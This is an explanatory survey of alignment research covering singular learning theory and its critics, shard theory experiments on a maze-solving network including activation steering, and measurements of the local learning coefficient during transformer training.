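When Timaeus announced its plans in late 2023, a reader asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions happen in networks larger than toy models. The loss sometimes stays flat, drops steeply and then levels off, but this S-shape can have a simpler cause than a phase transition. Suppose a network has to make the product of two numbers, a and b, equal to 1, and both start at 0.01. At first the gradient for each number is nearly proportional to the other, which is small, so both hardly move. As they grow, each makes the other grow faster, and the loss suddenly falls. The reader thought attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text, might produce S-curves in this way, since several matrices have to work together before a head is useful.

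One of the researchers behind the toy model experiment replied that the answer depended on the kind of transition. Dynamical transitions are easy to observe. Given enough data, a dynamical transition has a Bayesian transition behind it if the later solution has a lower loss and a higher λ, which researchers can check by estimating λ. The researcher conceded that nobody had yet shown that Bayesian transitions occur in larger networks, but was reasonably confident that they do.

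Any sudden improvement that also makes the network more complex will pass that test. The reader suspected that simple cases with several interacting parts, like the two numbers, would pass too. Passing is therefore weak evidence that SLT explains a particular drop in loss. A stage in which complexity falls while the loss stays flat would be better evidence, because the account based on interacting parts gives no reason to expect one.

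The loss curves of large language models are also mostly smooth, which is awkward for the theory. Murfet told Filan that this is because a large model learns many things at once. One part might be stuck on a plateau while another steadily memorises the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. Transitions would then be local, each affecting some of the weights or some kinds of text. This is plausible, but a smooth loss curve then no longer counts against the theory, and researchers have to measure parts of a network separately to test it.

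### Skalse's criticism

SLT's supporters also suggested that it could explain why neural networks generalize, or perform well on data outside the training set. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images and generalize well, even though many other ways of fitting those images would generalize badly. In SLT, Bayesian learning favours solutions with low λ, and the expected error on new data exceeds the unavoidable error by about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. With λ = 5 and n = 1,000, the excess would be 0.005.

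Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, replied that a low λ does not have to mean a simple function. Skalse gave the example of a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to x⁴. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to x⁴, whose coefficient is a product of five. If the only data point is y = 1 at x = 1, the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit equally well. Skalse argued that such a model would favour complicated polynomials, because more of its parameters could vary without changing the polynomial.

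Murfet was not sure which function had the lower λ, but both have the same λ. Each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 whether or not its target is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the model can express. Murfet agreed, however, that someone could build a model in which the more complicated function had the lower λ, which is enough for Skalse's argument.

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, questioned Skalse's further claim that SLT ignores how parameters map to functions, since λ depends on that mapping. He is correct, but this does not answer the main objection, because we can't conclude from SLT that networks generalize well without finding out whether λ is low for the functions that matter.

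In the discussion under Skalse's post, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how models with so many parameters can generalize at all, which Murfet thought SLT had come close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Murfet accepted that SLT did not answer this second question, that some people had come to believe it did, and that the criticism of how supporters had presented the theory was fair. SLT reduced the question to a narrower one, why λ is low for networks trained on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction was not trivial, but preferred to study how parameters map to functions directly, since simple functions seem to correspond to exponentially more parameter settings.

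Another commenter tried to explain part of why simple data would lead to low λ. Suppose a network with three neurons per layer generated the data and the learner has four per layer. The learner can vary the spare neuron's weights, or shift work between neurons, without changing the result, so λ is low. If the network that generated the data also had four, the learner would have no spare neuron. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network. The argument does connect simple data with low λ, but only when "simple" means that a small network could have generated the data.

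Skalse separately objected to theorems about unlimited data because classical learning theory already explains why well-behaved models generalize in that case, and the mystery is why networks generalize with relatively little data. Murfet answered that experiments would have to determine how much data the formula needs, and that it had worked surprisingly well with small datasets. It did for the toy network, but Dmitry Vaintrob warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that its errors could be enormous in networks with very many parameters when data are limited.

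*From SLT to AIT* (2025) partly answers this objection. It derives a limit on a Bayesian learner's total prediction error that holds for any amount of data, even if the data change in character between training and use. The learner's total error is at most that of any chosen setting of the network's parameters, plus a small amount, plus the number of bits needed to specify a function close enough to the one that setting computes. This related result replaces the free energy formula, but does not show that the formula itself is accurate for small datasets. It also does not answer Skalse's main objection. It is still a conjecture that functions with short programs take few bits to specify in a transformer, and *From SLT to AIT* gives polynomials as a case where the equivalence probably fails.

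Skalse also noted that some of SLT's conclusions rely on the loss being analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The loss is not analytic for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Larsson's result needs the same assumption, so it does not solve this problem.

Skalse believed that experiments had shown Bayesian learning and gradient descent to be quite similar. Murfet, who defended singular learning theory, thought they differed more. Another participant said that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the answers when a general solution is available, and took this as a sign that the two processes are very different. Skalse replied that a Bayesian learner would also choose memorisation some of the time. Comparing how often each process memorises would settle this.

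### The complaint about usefulness

In a later discussion, a critic accepted that SLT might describe training better than earlier theories, but could not think of a use for it that was both plausible and important. The critic said that researchers who had used the LLC to find stages in a small transformer could instead have tested the model's abilities directly at different points in training.

Murfet answered that alignment often comes down to generalization. Several networks may have the same low loss and equally good scores on safety tests but behave differently in new situations. SLT addresses which of them training is likely to produce, and λ is the natural quantity to measure. The experiments so far were meant to show that researchers could measure λ in real networks and that it reflected real changes. Murfet also pointed to the forecast of stages in which loss stays flat while complexity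 falls. The team had since found one such stage in its language models and two in transformers trained on regression problems, and doubted that anyone would have recognised these stages from the loss curve alone.

The critic granted that the theory had made correct, nontrivial predictions, but said that this did not make it useful and that a notable improvement in predicting how models behave would be more persuasive. Murfet conceded that there was not yet proof of the theory's practical value. Supporters have since tried to provide that proof by using the theory to choose training data, as in *Patterning* (2026), which aims to control which of several equally accurate solutions a network learns.

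## Experiments on a maze-solving network

The agent in Turner's red-exit forecast closely resembled networks that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already trained to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. In early 2023, Turner and a small team looked for anything like shards in one of these networks, as part of MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers.

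The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory of earlier steps. It takes in a picture of the whole maze and gives probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. The mouse it controls starts at the bottom left, and during training the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 region at the top right. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese almost every time. When the experimenters then let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

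### What people expected

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers to write down their predictions before the team released any results. The team had just finished its first round of experiments, and its members had recorded their own predictions along the way. Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

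The central question from TurnTrout offered three descriptions of the network's goals, and five people answered it:

| Respondent | One goal that it plans towards | Several goals, each active in some contexts | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had already discussed the results with the team | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected several algorithms working at once | 0.5% | No figure | 99% |
| Expected filters that push the mouse up and right | 10% | 60% | 30% |
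| Expected a direct walk to the top right | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Had studied a network trained on a similar game | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, concluded that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. Only one respondent had given that answer better than even odds, and the four who put a number on it averaged 34%. But four of the five had already thought a single goal very unlikely, so the result is less of a success for shard theory than those odds suggest. If anything surprised them, it was that the network was not stranger. The boundary between "several goals" and "something stranger" is also vague. In some mazes the mouse settles well below the top right corner, and the team itself wrote that the goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right", so someone who had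 bet on "something stranger" could claim to have been right. One respondent answered "conclude what you want%" when asked whether the team would conclude that the network combined two sub-policies.

The narrower questions are easier to score. One respondent estimated how likely each distance was to affect the mouse's choice after controlling for the others, and gave probabilities of 70% to 90% to the three that Mini and colleagues later kept. But the same person gave 92% to the number of steps between the cheese and the top right, an effect that has the wrong sign in the published analysis. The respondent who had talked to the team expected straight-line distance to matter, and wrongly expected distance through the maze not to.

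Three people estimated an 85% to 92% chance that an edit could halve how often the mouse got the cheese without much harm to its pursuit of the corner. They estimated a 50% to 70% chance that an edit could cut it by 90%. The team's edit lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese, at the point where the routes divide, from 0.81 to 0.03. This suggests that they were right about both, although the question was about how often the mouse got the cheese, which is a slightly different measure.

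### How the mouse chooses

In many mazes the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separate at some square, where the mouse has to choose. Mini and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had such a fork and had the cheese outside the training region. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Three features gave the right answer 82.4% of the time in mazes held back from the fitting:

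- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Using the three features removes a bit more than a third of that baseline's errors. This is good evidence that the choice depends on the layout of the maze, but it leaves more than one choice in six unexplained. Some of that must be chance, since the mouse's actions are sampled from the probabilities the network outputs.

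An earlier version of the analysis had a fourth feature, the distance from the fork to the 5×5 region. The mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was further from that region, the opposite of what the team expected. A reader warned that regressions on strongly correlated features can mislead, even about the direction of an effect. The team reran the analysis on many random subsets of the features, concluded that the fourth feature's apparent effect was an artefact, and dropped the feature.

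Dependence on layout does not by itself show that the network has shards, because a planner that values rewards less the longer they take to reach would also prefer cheese that is fewer steps away. The team described a planner that might explain the effect of the corner too. It would get some reward each turn for being near the top right and a fixed reward for the cheese, without knowing that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubted that such a planner would match the mouse's choices in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

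That leaves the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which should affect an agent with a shard that responds to nearness but should not affect a planner. Before the project began, Turner had proposed only one behavioural experiment, a test for this effect, and had used shard theory to predict the result. His prediction is the best example of a shard theory prediction that came before the data and conflicted with a clear rival.

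The effect is small and not very stable. When Mini and colleagues removed this distance from the regression, accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 81.7%. On a second batch of 10,000 mazes, removing it made no difference. The two distances from the fork are also closely correlated (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate. Mini and colleagues said they were more cautious about this feature than about the number of steps.

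They also ran the regression on 13 networks, each trained with the cheese in a region of a different size. More steps to the cheese made the mouse less likely to choose it in all 13. Greater straight-line distance had the same effect in nine, no effect in three, and the opposite effect in one. The effect of straight-line distance was strongest in the network the team had chosen to study. Some of the variation is probably noise, because each regression used only about 550 mazes. Still, trained agents may rely on nearness less than the best-known example suggests.

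The prediction can also be made without shard theory. The respondent who expected straight-line distance to matter reasoned that the simplest thing for such a network to learn was to go right in general and to go to the cheese when close to it. This reasoning doesn't rely on a theory of values, though the respondent had talked to the team, so the forecast was not fully independent.

Two of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained fit shard theory poorly. In training, the cheese was always in the top right square for one network and within the top right 2×2 squares for the other. Neither network pursued cheese outside the top right region, even though cheese had accompanied every reward and they could surely have learned to detect a yellow square. David Udell's overview had predicted that simple agents would pick up many of the cues that accompany reward, but these agents seem to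 have learned only one proxy. Agents did learn to seek the cheese when its position varied enough that going to the corner no longer sufficed. That fits a simpler view, in which training teaches a network little more than what it needs to earn the reward.

### Inside the network

A network turns its input into an output through a series of intermediate numbers, called activations. About halfway through, the maze network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids called channels. Each channel is a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high values at the location of the cheese.

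To test whether the network used these channels to locate the cheese, they replaced the activations in all 11 with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

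A control experiment gives a less tidy picture. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the probabilities of all actions, across every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese mattered for the cheese channels and not for the others. But swapping the cheese channels had about 70% as much effect when the cheese had not moved as when it had. Mini and colleagues acknowledged that position mattered less than it should if the channels carried only that information. They suggested that they might have happened to pick channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour.

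They then tried to steer the mouse by setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels to 5.5, roughly nine times the value that normally marks the cheese. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right corner.

Mini and colleagues measured how well their edits steered the mouse by averaging the probability of taking the correct step along the direct route to a target. In 13×13 mazes with no cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because the probabilities multiply, a mouse with a 0.647 chance at each step would follow a ten-step route without any other moves only about 1.3% of the time, although it could still reach the target with extra moves. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit,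 so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

Respondents to the questionnaire had estimated a 1% to 40% chance that the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places, in at least three-quarters of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01% of the activations. Editing one activation, or 0.003% of the total, was within that limit, but nobody had defined "a range of places". The team guessed that even editing about 11 activations (0.03%) could send the mouse to the top left only about half the time and to the bottom right about one time in seven.

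One reader asked why the team described the edited channel as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only record where the network takes the cheese to be. Turner replied that any motivation must be made of parts that look unmotivated on their own, and that he counted changing where the agent thinks the cheese is as changing its cheese-seeking. That is a reasonable use of "motivation", but it weakens the evidence for shards, because a planner with cheese as its only goal would also need to record where the cheese is, and false information would mislead it in the same way. The experiment shows that the network uses a record of the cheese's location, but not what makes it act on that record in some mazes and not in others, which is what shard theory is about.

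A later student project came closer to answering that question. It put the mouse in an empty space without walls and compared its behaviour with and without cheese. The cheese strongly affected the mouse's direction when it was nearby and hardly at all when it was far away. In most layers of the network, however, a simple statistical test could perfectly detect whether there was cheese, wherever the mouse was. The network therefore had the information at every distance but acted on it only at close range, as a shard that responds to nearness would. But the network had trained in mazes full of walls, and its behaviour in an empty space was odd in other ways. Without cheese, the mouse headed for the top right only when near an edge or a corner, and showed no clear preference in the middle.

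In ordinary mazes, at least, the mouse manages detours that shallow heuristics could not. The evidence therefore favours two competent tendencies over such heuristics, but it doesn't clearly favour the two tendencies over a planner that values both the cheese and the corner.

### Would a better agent just seek the cheese?

A critic of the project thought the network was too weak to tell researchers much about capable agents. The critic predicted that as agents improve, "it is trying to get the cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description of their behaviour than any list of shards, and that this will happen at or even below human-level ability. As a test, the critic suggested using the same mazes to train DreamerV3, a more sophisticated algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to improve its decisions. The critic gave a 50% chance that a version of DreamerV3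 would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%.

Turner replied that the network was not weak, because it almost always succeeded in training and a network with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned the task. Even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner instead. He said he would be somewhat surprised by a score above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%.

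The two disagreed less about a change to the training data. The critic suggested placing the cheese in 25 squares scattered around the maze instead of 25 in one corner, and Turner agreed that this might well produce something closer to a pure cheese-seeker. This concession is important because if varied training removes the competing goals, the maze network shows what happens when training leaves the intended goal ambiguous, and is weak evidence about agents trained on a wide range of tasks. Lawrence Chan had made a similar point about path dependence. But developers can never vary everything, so any real training process will leave some ambiguity.

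### Training agents on one goal after another

The maze project studied networks that someone else had trained, so it provided little evidence about how a history of rewards produces particular goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied that history systematically. Their agents moved through 8×8 mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them further on the same goal or a different one, for 108 agents in all. They trained another 190 agents with a second, worthless object in some mazes.

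Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on as a goal, and tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs. Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so the choices could have been erratic.

Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess player's rating. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than colour, and crosses attracted them most strongly.

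Earlier training also clearly affected what the agents valued later. Agents still valued the features of their first goal after a second stage of training in which those features earned no reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and learned to value the new feature of the second goal much less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain all this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises its total value towards a fixed target, and its features share the increase. In the simplest version, where both features of a goal learn equally fast, each one gains

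(target − current value of the goal) / 2

For example, if the target is 4 and every feature starts at zero, the model gives these results:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After learning to seek red crosses, the agent already gives a black cross a value of 2. The black cross needs only 2 more, so black gains 1 instead of 2. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Given a red and a black object of the same shape, the agent prefers red, even though its most recent goal was black.

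The full model allows features to be learned at different speeds and to affect one another. It has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, each of which has 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

This is the best evidence so far that developers could learn to predict an agent's values from its rewards. It also bears on shard theory's claim that values depend heavily on the path of training. A version of the model that considered only the last stage of training did worse, so earlier training matters. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, which suggests that in these agents the order of the goals mattered much less than which goals they had trained on. The agents' preference for shape over colour also matches a known bias of convolutional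 networks, the architecture used here, which is a reason to doubt that architecture has little influence on values. Brown and Young could not check this directly because they tested only one architecture, with one random seed for each agent.

The results are harder to interpret as evidence for shards themselves. An agent that values redness and crosses separately has several learned influences on its decisions, as shard theory predicts. But if one fixed score per object predicts most choices, the agent also looks much like a planner with consistent preferences and some noise. Brown and Young averaged over many random mazes, so any effect of distance or position would have disappeared from the scores. They could test for such effects by checking whether an agent's preferences reverse when the less valued object is closer in a straight line but the path to it is no shorter. They were inspired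 partly by psychologists' models of how animals learn associations, so any success of their model supports that older tradition at least as much as shard theory.

### From the cheese vector to language models

The most influential product of the maze project was a simple method for editing a network's activations. The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations as the mouse moved around, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

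They made a similar vector for the top right corner by comparing the original maze with one whose open path reached higher up. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which surprised the team. But each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not draw the mouse more strongly towards the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

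In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner guessed that the same method would work on language models. One could run a model on prompts that lead to kind and unkind answers, take the difference in activations, and add it whenever the model runs. He estimated a 60% chance that such edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values without further training. He lowered this to 35% in early March, after several other vectors failed on the maze agent, and raised it to 65% five days later because of new results. He published all three estimates together, so readers must rely on his own account of the first.

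Later that year Turner and colleagues used the method to steer GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, while other researchers were developing similar techniques. Researchers then applied a version of the method to Llama 2, a larger model from Meta. In 2024 Anthropic demonstrated Golden Gate Claude, a model with altered activations that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. By then Turner regarded the conjecture as his most successful prediction. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, and Turner had drawn on earlier work that looked for a direction representing truth. But he saw that the method might apply widely, which many of his colleagues did not believe at the time.

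Turner said that he would not have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory, so the theory deserves some credit as a source of ideas. But the success of steering does not show that the theory is true. Steering works if a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations and later parts of the network use that direction. This could be true of an agent with many shards, a planner with one goal, or a language model with no stable goals. Making a model talk constantly about a bridge is weak evidence about what it values or whether its values depend on context.

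The cheese vector has the same limitation. In many mazes, subtracting it had almost exactly the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. That would explain why adding the vector did nothing, because the cheese was already in the network's input, and why the vector stopped working when the cheese was somewhere else. If so, subtracting the vector mostly removed information about the cheese rather than weakening the network's tendency to pursue it. An edit that changed only how strongly the mouse pursued the cheese, and left the network's representation of its location intact, would be better evidence for a cheese shard.

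## Measurements of networks during training

In 2023, the founders of developmental interpretability proposed that much of a network's important structure forms at phase transitions. At the time, Timaeus did not know how common these transitions were, or whether anyone could estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity from singular learning theory (SLT), in a realistic network. Timaeus and its collaborators have since measured the LLC in several small networks during training, and Timaeus says it has verified the "key predictions" of the programme.

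### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can directly compute the volume of good parameter settings, which defines the LLC, in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues devised an indirect method, which Hoogland and colleagues used in their 2024 study of two small transformers:

1. Start from the network's current parameters and note the loss.
2. Take a small step that combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards the starting point, and random noise.
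3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, in several independent chains.
4. Average the loss over all the steps, subtract the starting loss, and multiply by a constant, nβ.

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss − starting loss)

The constant nβ also sets the strength of the push towards lower loss. If the noise can move many parameters without raising the loss much, the estimate is low. For example, without the pull, a network with one parameter w, a loss of w² and nβ = 100 has an average loss of 0.005 along the chain, which gives an estimate of 0.5. With a loss of w⁴, the average is 0.0025 and the estimate is 0.25. Both estimates match the exact values.

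The method needs careful tuning. If the steps are too large, the estimate diverges, and if they are too small, the chains end before the estimate has settled. If the pull is too weak, a chain can escape to a better solution nearby. Its loss may then drop below the starting loss and make the estimate negative, although a true LLC is always positive. Chen and colleagues got negative values for some of the simplest solutions in their toy network, though the estimates still put the solutions in the right order. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail earlier in training.

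The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. One would expect the chains to move toward lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by making the pull toward the starting point strong enough, but they had no theory of why this works. They speculated that the method might be measuring the LLC of another function for which the network's current position is an equilibrium.

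A strong pull also distorts the estimate. In the example with a loss of w², a pull as strong as the push towards lower loss halves the estimate to 0.25, which is the correct value for w⁴. The same pull would distort the estimate less for a steeper loss, such as 10w². The estimate therefore depends partly on steepness, which does not affect the true LLC. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so they cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate. They trust only the order of the estimates. If one part of a network has a higher estimate than another, they believe its true LLC is higher too.

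For a language model with 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on one graphics processor to estimate the LLC at all the saved checkpoints of a training run. They cut this to about two hours by using fewer chains and a different kind of chip. They found that the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model a thousand times larger would take between 2,000 and 200,000 hours. A large company could afford this, but most academic groups could not.

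### The toy network

Before anyone measured the LLC in transformers, Chen and colleagues tracked it in their toy network with 18 parameters, which they trained by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. In one set of runs, they started the network close to a poor solution with four corners so that it would pass through several other solutions during training. In another, they used 400 starting points drawn from the Bayesian distribution for 100 examples.

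The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The plateaus matched the losses of solutions that Chen and colleagues had worked out mathematically, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. SLT led them to expect this pattern, but it is not distinctive to SLT. Researchers at Anthropic had already seen the plateaus and drops when they introduced this kind of network in 2022. Mathematicians had also shown that much simpler networks, with no nonlinear units, learn solutions of increasing complexity.

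One detail fits the theory badly. Some runs moved from the pentagon, which leaves out one input, to a variant that always outputs the average value for the missing input. This lowered the loss from 0.069 to 0.062 and raised the LLC from 7 to 8.5. The hexagon also has an LLC of 8.5, but its loss is 0.048. By the two main terms of the free energy formula, the hexagon therefore has lower free energy than the variant for any number of examples, yet gradient descent reached the variant and never the hexagon.

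### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression model with about 50,000. The language model had two layers, which contained only attention heads. The regression model received sequences of input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, and had to predict the output for the next input. To do well, it had to work out the rule from the sequence, an ability called in-context learning.

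They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and put a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. This divided each training run into five stages. They then looked for changes in the models' structure and behaviour that coincided with the stages:

| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow which |
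| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their positions |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads start to focus on the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| Language | 17,000 onwards | None found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
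| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights shrink to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression | 320,000 onwards | None found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For instance, in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the language model became much better at completing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance.

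Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points, and the first four stages of the language model and all five stages of the regression model appeared every time. The stage boundaries depend on how much one smooths the curve and how flat it must be to count as level, but once chosen, these settings apply to the whole run without further judgement.

Some of this could have been found without SLT. In the regression model, two of the four boundaries are clearly visible in the loss. Researchers at Anthropic had already shown in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, and Hoogland and colleagues chose their language model's design so that they could compare results. But the boundaries in the language model are harder to see in the loss, and standard measures of the loss's curvature detected only one of the four boundaries in the regression model. The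 LLC can also be used without knowing what the network is about to learn, whereas a test for induction heads is useful only to someone who already knows about them.

The study's weakness is that Hoogland and colleagues interpreted the stages after drawing the boundaries between them. They examined many measures of structure and behaviour, which made it more likely that at least one would change during any given stage. Some changes also began before the stage they seem to belong to. For example, the heads that later carried out induction started to connect with each other in the second stage, before any change in the model's outputs or in what the heads attended to. A better test would fix both the method for drawing boundaries and the list of expected changes before training a new kind of network.

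### Stages in which complexity falls

The LLC, a measure of a network's complexity, fell in the third stage of the language model's training and in the third and fourth stages of the regression model's. Murfet had forecast stages in which the LLC falls while the loss stays flat. This is the most distinctive forecast about ordinary training that the measurements support, because the usual picture is that networks only become more complex.

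In the regression model, the fall probably reflects a real simplification. Over the same period, many weights in the model's normalisation layers, which rescale activations, went to zero. The model came to compute its answer from a handful of dimensions, so changing many of its parameters no longer affected the output. Hoogland and colleagues thought this explained part of the fall. They were less sure what had simplified in the language model.

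The match with the forecast is not exact, because the regression model was still improving on typical sequences while its LLC fell. If a later solution is both simpler and more accurate, the formula gives it a lower free energy for any amount of data, which doesn't explain why it comes late. The delay must depend on the path that training takes. Hoogland and colleagues wrote that no existing theory of how networks develop accounts for these stages, although the formula does give a simpler solution with the same loss a lower free energy. Other researchers, without using SLT, had also seen networks become simpler during training, for example after a language model learned syntax.

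### Telling attention heads apart

An LLC for the whole network does not show which part is changing. Using the same design of language model, Wang and colleagues let only the parameters of one attention head move during the random walk, which gives an LLC for that head. They also computed the loss on different data, such as computer code, to see how much the head had learned about those data.

At first the curves for different heads looked alike, but they separated as training went on. A standard clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into the same types that Wang and colleagues had identified from their behaviour. Some were induction heads, some attended to the current or previous token, and the rest mostly predicted "multigrams", common groups of tokens that need not be next to each other. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams had a higher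 LLC than heads that followed simple rules. This is good evidence that the estimates track something like how long a description of a head's behaviour would be.

Wang and colleagues also predicted that induction heads would have a higher LLC on code than on ordinary text, because code constantly repeats variable names and syntax. They predicted that heads specialised in multigrams uncommon in code would have a lower LLC on code. Both predictions were correct. But anyone who knows what induction heads do would expect them to matter more for code, so the result is better evidence for the measurement than for SLT.

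Two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. This suggested a less obvious prediction, that this head specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code. When Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn, this one mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters. They judged this from the examples on which disabling a head did the most harm, so the result is suggestive rather than a precise measurement.

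Wang and colleagues' most interesting result was a previously undescribed circuit. They generated text with a one-layer transformer, which can handle only simple multigrams, and measured how much information each head held about that text. In the third stage of training, this measure began to fall for multigram heads in the first layer and rise for heads in the second. They suspected that the first-layer heads were losing information about simple multigrams and starting to pass information to the second layer, which could then predict more complex ones.

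They tested this on a second-layer head that specialised in closing brackets. If the first-layer heads had begun to support it, cutting off their input should hurt its performance on nested brackets, which are harder to match. Performance did fall, starting at about the time they expected. By the end of training, the same edit had little effect on simple brackets.

Disabling heads had not revealed this change, because the first-layer heads seemed to be involved in predicting multigrams all along. Researchers therefore used a tool derived from SLT to find a change they would probably have missed. This shows that the tool is useful, but it does not confirm SLT's account of training, because none of the steps relies on the free energy formula or on the change being a phase transition.

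### Transformers that generalise first and memorise later

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the formula in a transformer. The network had two layers and 2.65 million parameters, and it learned regression problems much like those above. Each sequence contained 16 examples of a rule made up of eight numbers. Unlike in the earlier problems, the rules came from a fixed list, and Carroll and colleagues varied its length, M, from 1 to 32,768. They also trained a network on an unlimited supply of rules.

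The network can solve these problems well in two ways. It can memorise the list and work out which rules fit the examples, or it can use ridge regression, a general statistical method that also works for rules not on the list. Memorising is always more accurate on the training data, but its advantage shrinks as the list gets longer.

With a short list of rules, the networks went straight to memorising. With between 16 and 128 rules, they came close to ridge regression and then switched to memorisation, so their performance on new rules improved and later got worse. With 362 rules or more, they reached ridge regression and kept using it. Networks with 182 or 256 rules ended up in between.

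Carroll and colleagues explained this as a changing balance between accuracy and complexity. The complexity of ridge regression does not depend on the length of the list, but the complexity of memorising grows with it. For a short list, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, so the free energy formula always favours it. For a list of medium length, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, and the formula favours it only until there are enough data. For a long list, the switch to memorising may come too late to observe. If memorising lowered the loss by 0.01 and raised the LLC by 20, as in the earlier example of solutions A and B, the switch would come at about 19,800 examples. If a longer list changed these figures to 0.001 and 40, it would come at about 527,000.

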